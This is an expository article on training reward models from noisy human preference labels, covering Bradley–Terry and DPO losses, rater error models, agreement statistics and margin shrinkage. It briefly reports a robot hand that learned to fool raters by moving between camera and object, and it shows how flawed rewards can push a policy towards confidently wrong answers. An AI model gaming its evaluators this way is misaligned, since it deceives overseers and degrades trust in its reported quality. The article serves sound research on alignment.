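# Learning reward models from unreliable preference labels, and correcting systematic rater error

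## Preference labels, reward models and the ways raters err

A preference label records which of two outputs a person judged to be better. Developers of language models and other agents collect many such labels and train on them, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. The people who give the labels are called raters, or sometimes annotators, labelers or teachers. Some of their labels are wrong, and a model that learns from wrong labels learns a partly wrong goal. The possible remedies depend on why the labels are wrong.

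### From comparisons to a reward

Most current practice descends from an experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Hired contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, in which a simulated robot or an Atari player attempted a task. They picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds, or marked the two as equally good. If they said they could not compare the clips, the pair was dropped from the data. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough to teach most of the tasks.

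For language models, raters compare texts instead of clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model's response was "Jacob Zuma", while another's was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second response. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's label together form one preference pair.

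A reward model turns many such pairs into a score $r(x, y)$ for any response $y$ to any prompt $x$. It is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. The data contain no scores, only choices, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives each competitor a positive strength $u$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$. If $u = e^{r}$, this becomes

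$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$. Only the difference between the two scores, the margin, enters the formula. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own.

Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. If $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the other one, the loss to minimise is the negative log-likelihood

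$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The margin is 1 and $\sigma(1)=0.73$, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose Ramaphosa. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ for a Ramaphosa label and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ for a Zuma label. Learning depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, which has magnitude 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the surprising one, so the surprising label produces a gradient on the scores 2.7 times as large. In general the ratio is $e^{\text{margin}}$, which is about 55 at a margin of 4. A wrong label on a pair that the model already orders correctly by a large margin therefore gets nearly the largest weight the loss can give.

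Repetition offers limited protection against this. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One such leaderboard compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million contests, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a given response is typically compared with only one other response, once. Any averaging happens across different pairs that the network treats as similar.

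### From a reward to a policy

The policy is the model whose behaviour the developers want to change. They train it to produce responses with high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

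The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. A standard algorithm for this optimization is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them with the reward model and changes the policy in small steps. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an estimate. Under strong optimization, the policy can drift towards responses that score well because of a flaw in the reward model, and mislabelled pairs are one source of such flaws.

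Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known fact about the objective above: its best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. In a margin between two responses to the same prompt it cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

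$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference now serve as the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. As before, a pair's weight in the gradient increases with the margin by which the policy's implicit reward favours the rejected response. A mislabelled pair therefore has much the same effect as in reward modelling, but it changes the policy directly, with no separate reward model to inspect.

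### Near-ties, mistakes and differences of value

The Bradley–Terry model is probabilistic. If two responses have equal reward, it predicts an even split, and a rater who picks either one has made no mistake. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, each response has one true value, but each rater perceives it with a personal bias and picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's older model, which behaves almost identically. On this reading, the spread of opinion among raters sets the unit of reward. A margin of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of that spread, so 27 raters in 100 prefer the response with lower reward.

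A mistaken label is something else. The rater meant one response and recorded the other, or chose for a reason that they would withdraw if someone pointed it out. The simplest way to add such mistakes to the model is to let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels come out reversed, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do. For a true margin $m$, the chance of recording the better response is then

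$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m).$$

As $m$ grows, this probability approaches $1-\varepsilon$, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry probability approaches 1. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the same problem in 2017 by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. They reasoned that people have a constant probability of error, however obvious the comparison. Half of all random answers are right, so their assumption is the formula above with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. At a margin of 4, it raises the expected share of contrary labels from 1.8 to 6.6 per cent. At a margin of zero it changes nothing, because both labels are already equally likely.

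Nobody can separate the two sources of contrary labels by looking at one pair. A 70–30 split among raters fits either a margin of 0.85 with no labels reversed or a margin of 1.6 with one label in five reversed. "Correct" also has two meanings here. In the formula of Chowdhury and colleagues, the correct label is the one the rater would have recorded without the reversal, which may favour the slightly worse response. When an expert checks a label afterwards, it is correct if it picks the better response. The two meanings agree on clear pairs but can differ on near-ties, so a measured error rate depends partly on how many near-ties the dataset contains.

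Disagreement over values is different, because no single correct label exists. One person wants blunt feedback on a short story and another wants encouragement, and neither would change their mind after a second look. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat this as a choice between two models of labelling, one in which all raters share a single truth and one in which the truth may differ between raters. Collecting more ratings can help show which model fits. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the number of ratings grew, and noise alone could not explain it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that more than 30 per cent of examples in two public preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error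 explains fewer than a quarter of those cases.

A single reward function hides this kind of disagreement. If 60 per cent of people strongly want bluntness and 40 per cent strongly want encouragement, the fitted margin is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, the same as for two responses that everyone finds nearly equal. Correcting the minority's labels as errors would increase the margin and erase a real preference. Some conflicts, though, are errors on any view of values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset with quality grades as well as choices, and discards pairs in which the chosen response has the lower grade, since the two records contradict each other. It keeps pairs where raters agree on the order of the responses but differ over how good each one is.

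### What the errors depend on

The right correction for true mistakes depends most on what makes them more or less likely. Let $\varepsilon_j(x,y,y')$ be the probability that rater $j$, comparing responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, records the reverse of the correct label. Each kind of error corresponds to an assumption about this function.

**Uniform flips.** Every rater has the same error rate, $\varepsilon$, on every pair. The standard example is a misclick, where the rater prefers one response but presses the button for the other. This can happen as easily with poems as with proofs. Work on ordinary classification often allows two error rates, one for each true class. The equivalent in preference data would be a rater who accidentally presses the left button more often than the right. If the software shuffles the order of the responses, the two rates merge into one.

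**Errors that depend on the rater.** Here the error rate $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon_j$ for rater $j$. Raters often earn a fixed sum per comparison, which gives them a reason to cut corners (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A rater who clicks without reading has an error rate of one half, while a careful rater on the same task may have one near zero. Error rates can also differ because some raters know more than others. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. A rater with medical knowledge marks it true on both of two occasions. A rater without that knowledge marks it false both times, so asking the same person again would not expose the error.

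**Errors that depend on the pair.** Raters make almost no errors when comparing answers about the capital of France. But if they compare two long proofs of one theorem, one complete and the other with a gap forty lines in, few will find the gap, so even diligent raters are close to guessing. More time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. Theoretical work tends to tie difficulty to the true difference in reward. Sun and colleagues, for example, assume that the chance of a correct label rises from one half towards 1 as that difference grows. This is reasonable for two similar poems but fails for the proofs, because the true difference is large while the difference raters can see is small.

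**Biases that most raters share.** When each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes a majority vote less accurate. Suppose one answer is fluent and confident but gives the wrong dose of a medicine, while another is hesitant but gives the right dose. Raters who do not know the dose will probably choose the fluent answer, so the error rate on such pairs is above one half. If each rater errs independently 30 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 25 raters is wrong in about 2 per cent of cases. If each errs 60 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong in about 85 per cent. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which raters judged a robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for the object, because raters could not tell the difference from that camera angle.

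Raters can share a bias that does not come from the content of a response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stressful working conditions could shift what a whole workforce rewards. They present no new data, but their statistical point holds whatever the cause. Averaging over more labels reduces effects that are independent across raters and centred on the true preference, because these behave like extra noise, but it does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if the raters never influence one another.

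Real errors mix these kinds. For example, a tired rater comparing two hard proofs may pick the longer one. Chew and colleagues split labelling error into an item's difficulty, a rater's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. Estimating all three requires several raters per item and, ideally, repeated labels from the same rater. Even then, the split has no separate term for a bias that raters share. When most raters make the same mistake on an item, it counts as item difficulty if the true label is known, and otherwise looks like agreement.

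Every correction method makes some assumption about $\varepsilon_j(x,y,y')$. Loss functions that use a known error rate mostly assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped. Methods that score raters assume that raters differ in reliability and that what they tend to agree on is roughly right. Filters for suspicious labels assume that wrong labels stand out from the rest, so they can catch a misclick on an easy pair but not an error that comes from a popular misconception.

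Most of these ideas are older than reward learning. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used patient records to show how to estimate each observer's error rate when the true answers are unknown. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers. Research on crowdsourcing extended this model, for example by adding a difficulty for each item. Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced the uniform-flip model for classification. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to alter a loss function so that its average over flipped labels equals the original loss on clean ones. They reached over 88 per cent accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted. Chowdhury and colleagues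 applied this construction to DPO.

Crowdsourcing methods are harder to apply to preference data, since they rely on several people judging the same case. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the major public preference datasets either have one rater per example or merge the individual judgements into a single consensus label.

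## Measuring how unreliable the labels are

Before training, a developer can estimate how many labels are wrong by collecting a few extra ones. Five common checks each compare a label with another that should match it, so they miss errors that affect both labels in the same way.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters label the same pair | Slips, guessing, differences in skill or taste | Mistakes that both raters make |
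| One rater labels the same pair twice | Guessing and unstable judgements | Errors the rater repeats, such as a false belief |
| The pair returns with the responses in the opposite order | A habit of choosing the left or right response | Habits tied to content, such as choosing the longer answer |
| The question returns in different words | Judgements that depend on wording | A rater who always reads "helpful" in a sense nobody intended |
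| The pair has a gold label | Actual errors, including popular misconceptions | Errors on kinds of pair that have no gold labels |

### From agreement to an error rate

Under simple assumptions, agreement between raters converts into an error rate. Suppose that every pair has one correct label, and that two raters each record the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

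$$A=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{2A-1}\big).$$

Agreement of 73 per cent implies an error rate of about 0.16, and 63 per cent implies about 0.25. Two raters who only guess still agree half the time, so agreement in the sixties is worse than it looks. The equation has a second solution, $1-\varepsilon$, because raters who are nearly always wrong agree as often as raters who are nearly always right. Choosing the smaller solution assumes that raters do better than chance.

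Some of the best-known figures come from OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, which gives $\varepsilon\approx0.16$. A separate group, hired without the screening test that the first group had passed, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time.

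Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63 per cent agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. The formula for equal error rates fits this comparison poorly. If the two groups have different error rates, then $2A-1=(1-2\varepsilon_1)(1-2\varepsilon_2)$. If the researchers erred on 10 per cent of pairs, the crowdworkers would have erred on 34 per cent, well above the 25 per cent given by the equal-rate formula.

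Agreement is somewhat higher in newer datasets. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, human raters agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 random samples, or $\varepsilon\approx0.11$. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle several media, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a balanced choice between two options, alpha is close to $2A-1$, so 0.701 corresponds to about 85 per cent agreement. The raters were a small group of PhD students with a written criterion for each comparison, and the developers removed 15 per cent of the samples because the raters could not reach consensus. Removing contested pairs raises agreement on the rest whether or not the remaining labels are correct.

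Corrections for chance matter most when one answer dominates. Two people checking material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on the use of remembered preferences, agreed on 97.75 per cent of one set of judgements. Both gave one particular answer almost every time, so chance alone would have produced 97.77 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was −0.010. Shuffling left and right prevents this imbalance in ordinary preference pairs, but it can easily arise with rare flags such as "this response is dangerous".

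### When the calculation gives the wrong answer

The formula counts every disagreement as evidence of a mistake, including disagreements on near-ties. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater who makes no mistakes prefers the first response. If labels then flip at rate $\varepsilon$, agreement satisfies

$$2A-1=(1-2\varepsilon)^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(2p-1)^2\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if every pair is clear-cut and 0 if every pair is a tie. The agreement rate determines only the product, so it cannot separate the error rate from the share of near-ties. If half the pairs are exact ties and raters never err on the rest, they will agree on 75 per cent of pairs, and the simple formula will give an error rate of 0.15 even though the true rate is zero.

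In practice, the error rate can depend heavily on how hard the comparison is. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that researchers agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest. A naive conversion gives the same people an error rate of 0.23 on the hardest pairs and 0.11 on the easiest. They agreed on about 95 per cent of the comparisons they had discussed together. Many of the disagreements probably arose because one person had missed a detail, but discussion also makes the two labels dependent, so the 95 per cent figure can't be converted into an error rate.

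Differences in values have the same effect as near-ties. If 80 per cent of raters want blunt feedback on a story and 20 per cent want encouragement, two raters chosen at random agree 68 per cent of the time, and the formula returns 0.20, the size of the minority. Asking narrower questions sometimes removes part of the conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared one overall preference question with separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Agreement was 61.65 per cent on the overall question, 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. Raters evidently weighed the two qualities differently when they had to trade one against the other.

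Shared errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction, which is more dangerous because the data look good. Suppose a popular misconception affects 20 per cent of pairs, and raters choose wrongly on 90 per cent of those but only 5 per cent of the others. The true error rate is 22 per cent, but two raters will agree on 89 per cent of pairs, from which the formula gives an error rate of 6 per cent. In practice, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, since nobody expected them to check facts. If two crowdworkers both liked the links, their agreement would have counted as evidence that the labels were reliable.

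For the same reason, high agreement among model raters is weak evidence of accuracy. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90 per cent of samples, more often than people did, but models with similar training may well make the same mistakes. High reliability of average preferences is also weak evidence of accuracy. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human data in half and compared the average preferences. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. A second sample of similar raters would therefore give nearly the same averages, including any bias that most of them share.

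### Asking the same rater again

Having the same rater judge a pair twice keeps differences in values between people out of the measurement. It is also the only option when nobody else can judge the pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total. They preferred the same response again in 68.0 per cent of cases, with a rate of 73.9 per cent where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6 per cent where they had said "slightly better". The sample is small, and the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but occasional misclicks would not easily explain this much instability. The developers then kept only the "much better" pairs for testing their reward model.

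Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare repetition with checks by an expert. In their model a rater pays attention to a fraction $\eta$ of pairs and flips a coin on the rest. The two probabilities of agreement are

$$P(\text{agrees with expert})=\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{agrees with own earlier label})=\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, where $p$ and $p_e$ are the chances that an attentive rater and the expert prefer the first response, and $\delta$ measures how often an attentive rater changes their mind. On pairs that split people 60–40, $\bar c$ is 0.04. A fully attentive rater then agrees with the expert 52 per cent of the time and a rater who flips a coin agrees 50 per cent of the time, so they are almost impossible to tell apart. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues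 examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to judge reasonably reliably whether the rater is attentive. Repetition needs fewer labels whenever $1-\delta$ exceeds $\bar c$.

That advantage depends on assuming that $\delta$ is the same for every pair, but the three-day retest suggests that people are less consistent on close calls, which is where repetition was meant to help. Raters can also be consistent without judging quality. For example, a rater who always picks the longer response will match their earlier labels perfectly, so a bonus for consistency could reward that rule.

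Swapping the two responses before the repeat exposes a rater who always clicks left, but partial habits are harder to detect. A rater who clicks left without reading on a fifth of pairs and labels the rest correctly will match their earlier label on 84 per cent of ordinary repeats and 80 per cent of swapped ones. A hundred repeats are too few to establish that difference. Counting left clicks works far better. If the software randomises the order, this rater chooses left 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, and over 2,000 labels chance would usually shift that share by only about two points.

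*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined several of these checks. Raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They later rescored some pairs, after a long delay and in reversed order, and every new score was within a point of the original. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which received the top score in 46 of 48 judgements. However, similarity is probably easier to judge than quality, and identical pairs test only whether raters are paying attention.

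None of these methods work with ordinary users who click a preferred answer during a chat, because the developer can't control what they ask or whether they come back. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes drawing the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive people choose the stronger one 70 per cent of the time, a user who chooses it 60 per cent of the time, halfway between that and chance, looks about half attentive. However, a user who likes the weaker model's style would also look careless by this measure.

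### Whether raters hold the preference they report

The checks so far assume that the rater has a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt this. They cite survey research from the 1960s in which people gave nearly random answers when someone asked them the same political question again months later. They divide responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. They would exclude it or give it less weight.
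- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information but may change with the wording, so it calls for better questions.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when the rater has not read the response. The remedy is to fix the task or screen raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if it is not fully settled, and is suitable for training.

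They test for four kinds of consistency: over time, across equivalent wordings, across presentation orders, and between different items that involve the same value. For example, answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, while answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference.

They applied two of these tests to existing data. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses out of 100, they looked for pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, or 20 per cent. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 pairs gives 55 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

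In 44 inconsistently rated cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers classified these by hand as 25 non-attitudes (57 per cent), 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive. The ratings are clearly unstable, but the researchers' classifications are less certain. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they could imagine no reason for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in that category. Since they examined only inconsistent cases, the 57 per cent is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as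 a whole.

The wording test used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts chosen partly to provoke disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of the comparisons on these pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score was 79.6 for the first request and 64.7 for the second. Some raters may have seen a real difference between the requests, but if they did not, the wording alone changed the average.

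### Noise or a different view

Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency as a ratio, dividing the variance of the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than raters above it. The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

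The appendix breaks the result into two smaller counts. In simulated panels of five raters, using only consistent raters instead of everyone flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and using only inconsistent raters flipped 11. The headline figure seems to add these counts, which together make 18.7 per cent. Labels from panels of five are also unstable near the cut-off of 50 points. Repeating the comparison with a random half of the raters would help show how many flips come from sampling alone.

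The filter probably removed more than noise. The ratio contains no repeated items, and a rater who discriminates carefully between requests can also have a high value. For example, a rater who scores all privacy requests alike might give 80 to both a harmless question about how a school records grades and a request for a stranger's home address, while a rater who considers each request separately might give them 5 and 90. The second rater has more variance within the theme and a lower average. Differences like this could produce the link between inconsistency and leniency even if no one answered at random.

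Other evidence is mixed. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter did not obviously remove a recognisable group. But people within one group can hold different views, and *PluriHarms* found that traits such as education and experience of toxic content interacted with the content of the prompt to explain systematic disagreement in the scores. Settling the matter would require showing raters the same prompts twice, and the *PluriHarms* data contain no exact repeats. If lenient raters repeated their own scores as consistently as strict raters did, they would hold a different view. Until someone runs that test, removing high-ratio raters is best understood as a choice that makes the harm standard stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward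 model.

### Errors from a rater's temporary state

A rater's judgement may also change within a day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for the effect of stressful working conditions. They suspect that raters under strain come to prefer responses that validate feelings at once and delay practical advice. If 20 per cent of labels came from raters under strain, and strain raised their chance of choosing such a response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for these responses would rise by 3 points. A rise from 50 to 53 per cent adds 0.12 to the fitted margin.

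Their audit tests finished models on 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features such as how early the response validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers relative to redirection. The predicted effect should appear mainly on distressing prompts, whereas a general drift towards warmth should appear in every category.

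Nobody has yet reported results from this audit on real preference data. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for that model's DPO stage, so the pilot can test whether the measurements work but cannot show that strain affected a human rater. A direct test would follow individual raters over time and needs records of their sessions and the material they had seen, which companies rarely release. It would also test for ordinary fatigue, which should lower accuracy or consistency late in a session.

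### A short procedure

Suppose each rater will label 2,000 pairs. The following plan adds roughly a fifth to the cost of labelling, not counting the work of verifying gold labels.

1. Repeat about 100 pairs to each rater. Draw them at random within each type of content, and include pairs the rater called close. Leave at least 20 other items in between, preferably a day or more, and swap the order in half of them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 per rater. Twenty repeats can expose someone who is guessing, but if the true consistency is 80 per cent the margin of error is about 18 points, too wide for ranking raters.

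2. Send about 200 of the pairs to a second rater who cannot see the first label. Reword the question for some of them only if the new wording asks for the same thing.

3. Mix in about 100 gold items that look like ordinary work. Include hard pairs as well as obvious ones, since obvious ones measure little beyond attention, and place them throughout the session.

For a rater whose true error rate is 0.2, the standard error from 100 gold items is $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/100}=0.04$. A rater who gets 20 of them wrong has a 95 per cent interval of about 13 to 29 per cent. That rules out an excellent rater and one who guesses at random, but not an error rate of 15 or 25 per cent. Halving the interval takes 400 items. One hundred pairs labelled by two raters would give almost the same standard error, 0.039, if the assumptions behind the agreement formula held. Using gold labels does not require those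 assumptions, but the labels must be correct. If 5 per cent of them are wrong, a true error rate of 0.20 appears as 0.23.

The record for each label should include a pseudonymous rater identifier, the time, the position in the session, the seconds spent, the order of the responses on screen, the strength of the preference and the version of the instructions. It should also include the rater's breaks and recent exposure to distressing material. The individual labels should be kept even after they are merged into a consensus, because nobody can reconstruct a rater's error rate from the consensus alone.

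## What random errors do to the learned reward

Agreement among the InstructGPT contractors implied that about 16 per cent of their labels were wrong. The harm from these errors depends on which labels are wrong and how the developers use the reward model. If every label is equally likely to be reversed, a reward model trained on enough data still tends to rank responses correctly, but it underestimates how much better the good ones are.

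### How flips shrink the margins

If raters who make no mistakes prefer the first response with probability $p$, uniform flips change the recorded share to

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a preference of 0.9 appears in the data as 0.74. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no term for flips, so the best-fitting margin for the pair is the log-odds of the recorded share. The true margin is $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$, but the reward model learns $\log(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. For any true margin $m$, the learned margin is

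$$\tilde m=\log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{m}+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon\,e^{m}+1-\varepsilon}.$$

Since the recorded share cannot exceed 0.8, no learned margin can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4=1.39$.

| Error rate | True margin 1 | True margin 2.20 | True margin 4 | Highest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 4.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.52 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
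| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ rises with $p$ and equals 0.5 when $p$ does, so the better response in each pair still gets the higher score. Larger margins shrink proportionally more. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a margin near zero shrinks to 60 per cent of its size, while a margin of 4 shrinks to a third.

Contrary labels that come from ordinary uncertainty rescale the reward without imposing a ceiling. If raters are less decisive than the model assumes, and choose the better response with probability $\sigma(m/\gamma)$ for some $\gamma>1$, every learned margin is divided by $\gamma$.

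### Why the size of a margin matters

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues point out that any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough for this selection.

A policy trained with a KL penalty also responds to the size of the margin, since a margin of $m$ multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{m/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, the true margin of 2.20 multiplies them by 81, and the learned margin of 1.05 multiplies them by 8. Lowering $\beta$ can't fully correct this because large margins shrink by a larger factor than small ones, so any value that restores the small margins leaves the large ones too small.

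This can push the policy in the wrong direction, because training maximises average reward across prompts. Suppose that answering confidently without checking makes responses slightly better on three quarters of prompts, raising the true reward by 1, and dangerously wrong on the rest, lowering it by 4. The true average reward changes by $0.75-1.00=-0.25$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the learned margins are 0.57 and 1.32, so the learned average reward rises by $0.43-0.33=0.10$. Training would encourage the behaviour even though the reward model orders every pair correctly.

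*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes compressing rewards on purpose with a log-sigmoid transformation, so that improving an already good response adds less and less reward. The transformation flattens high rewards but keeps the penalty for very bad responses almost intact, whereas random label flips flatten both high and low rewards.

Small margins can also make training slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied policy gradient methods such as PPO. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores over responses that the initial policy is likely to produce. Even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it scores all those responses nearly alike. Shrinking every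 margin to 60 per cent of its size reduces $V$ to 36 per cent of its original value and raises this lower bound by a factor of 1.4. Developers commonly normalise rewards before training, which undoes any shrinkage that all margins share. But normalising cannot restore the lost contrast between large and small margins, and it amplifies estimation errors along with the signal.

### Shrinkage in trained reward models

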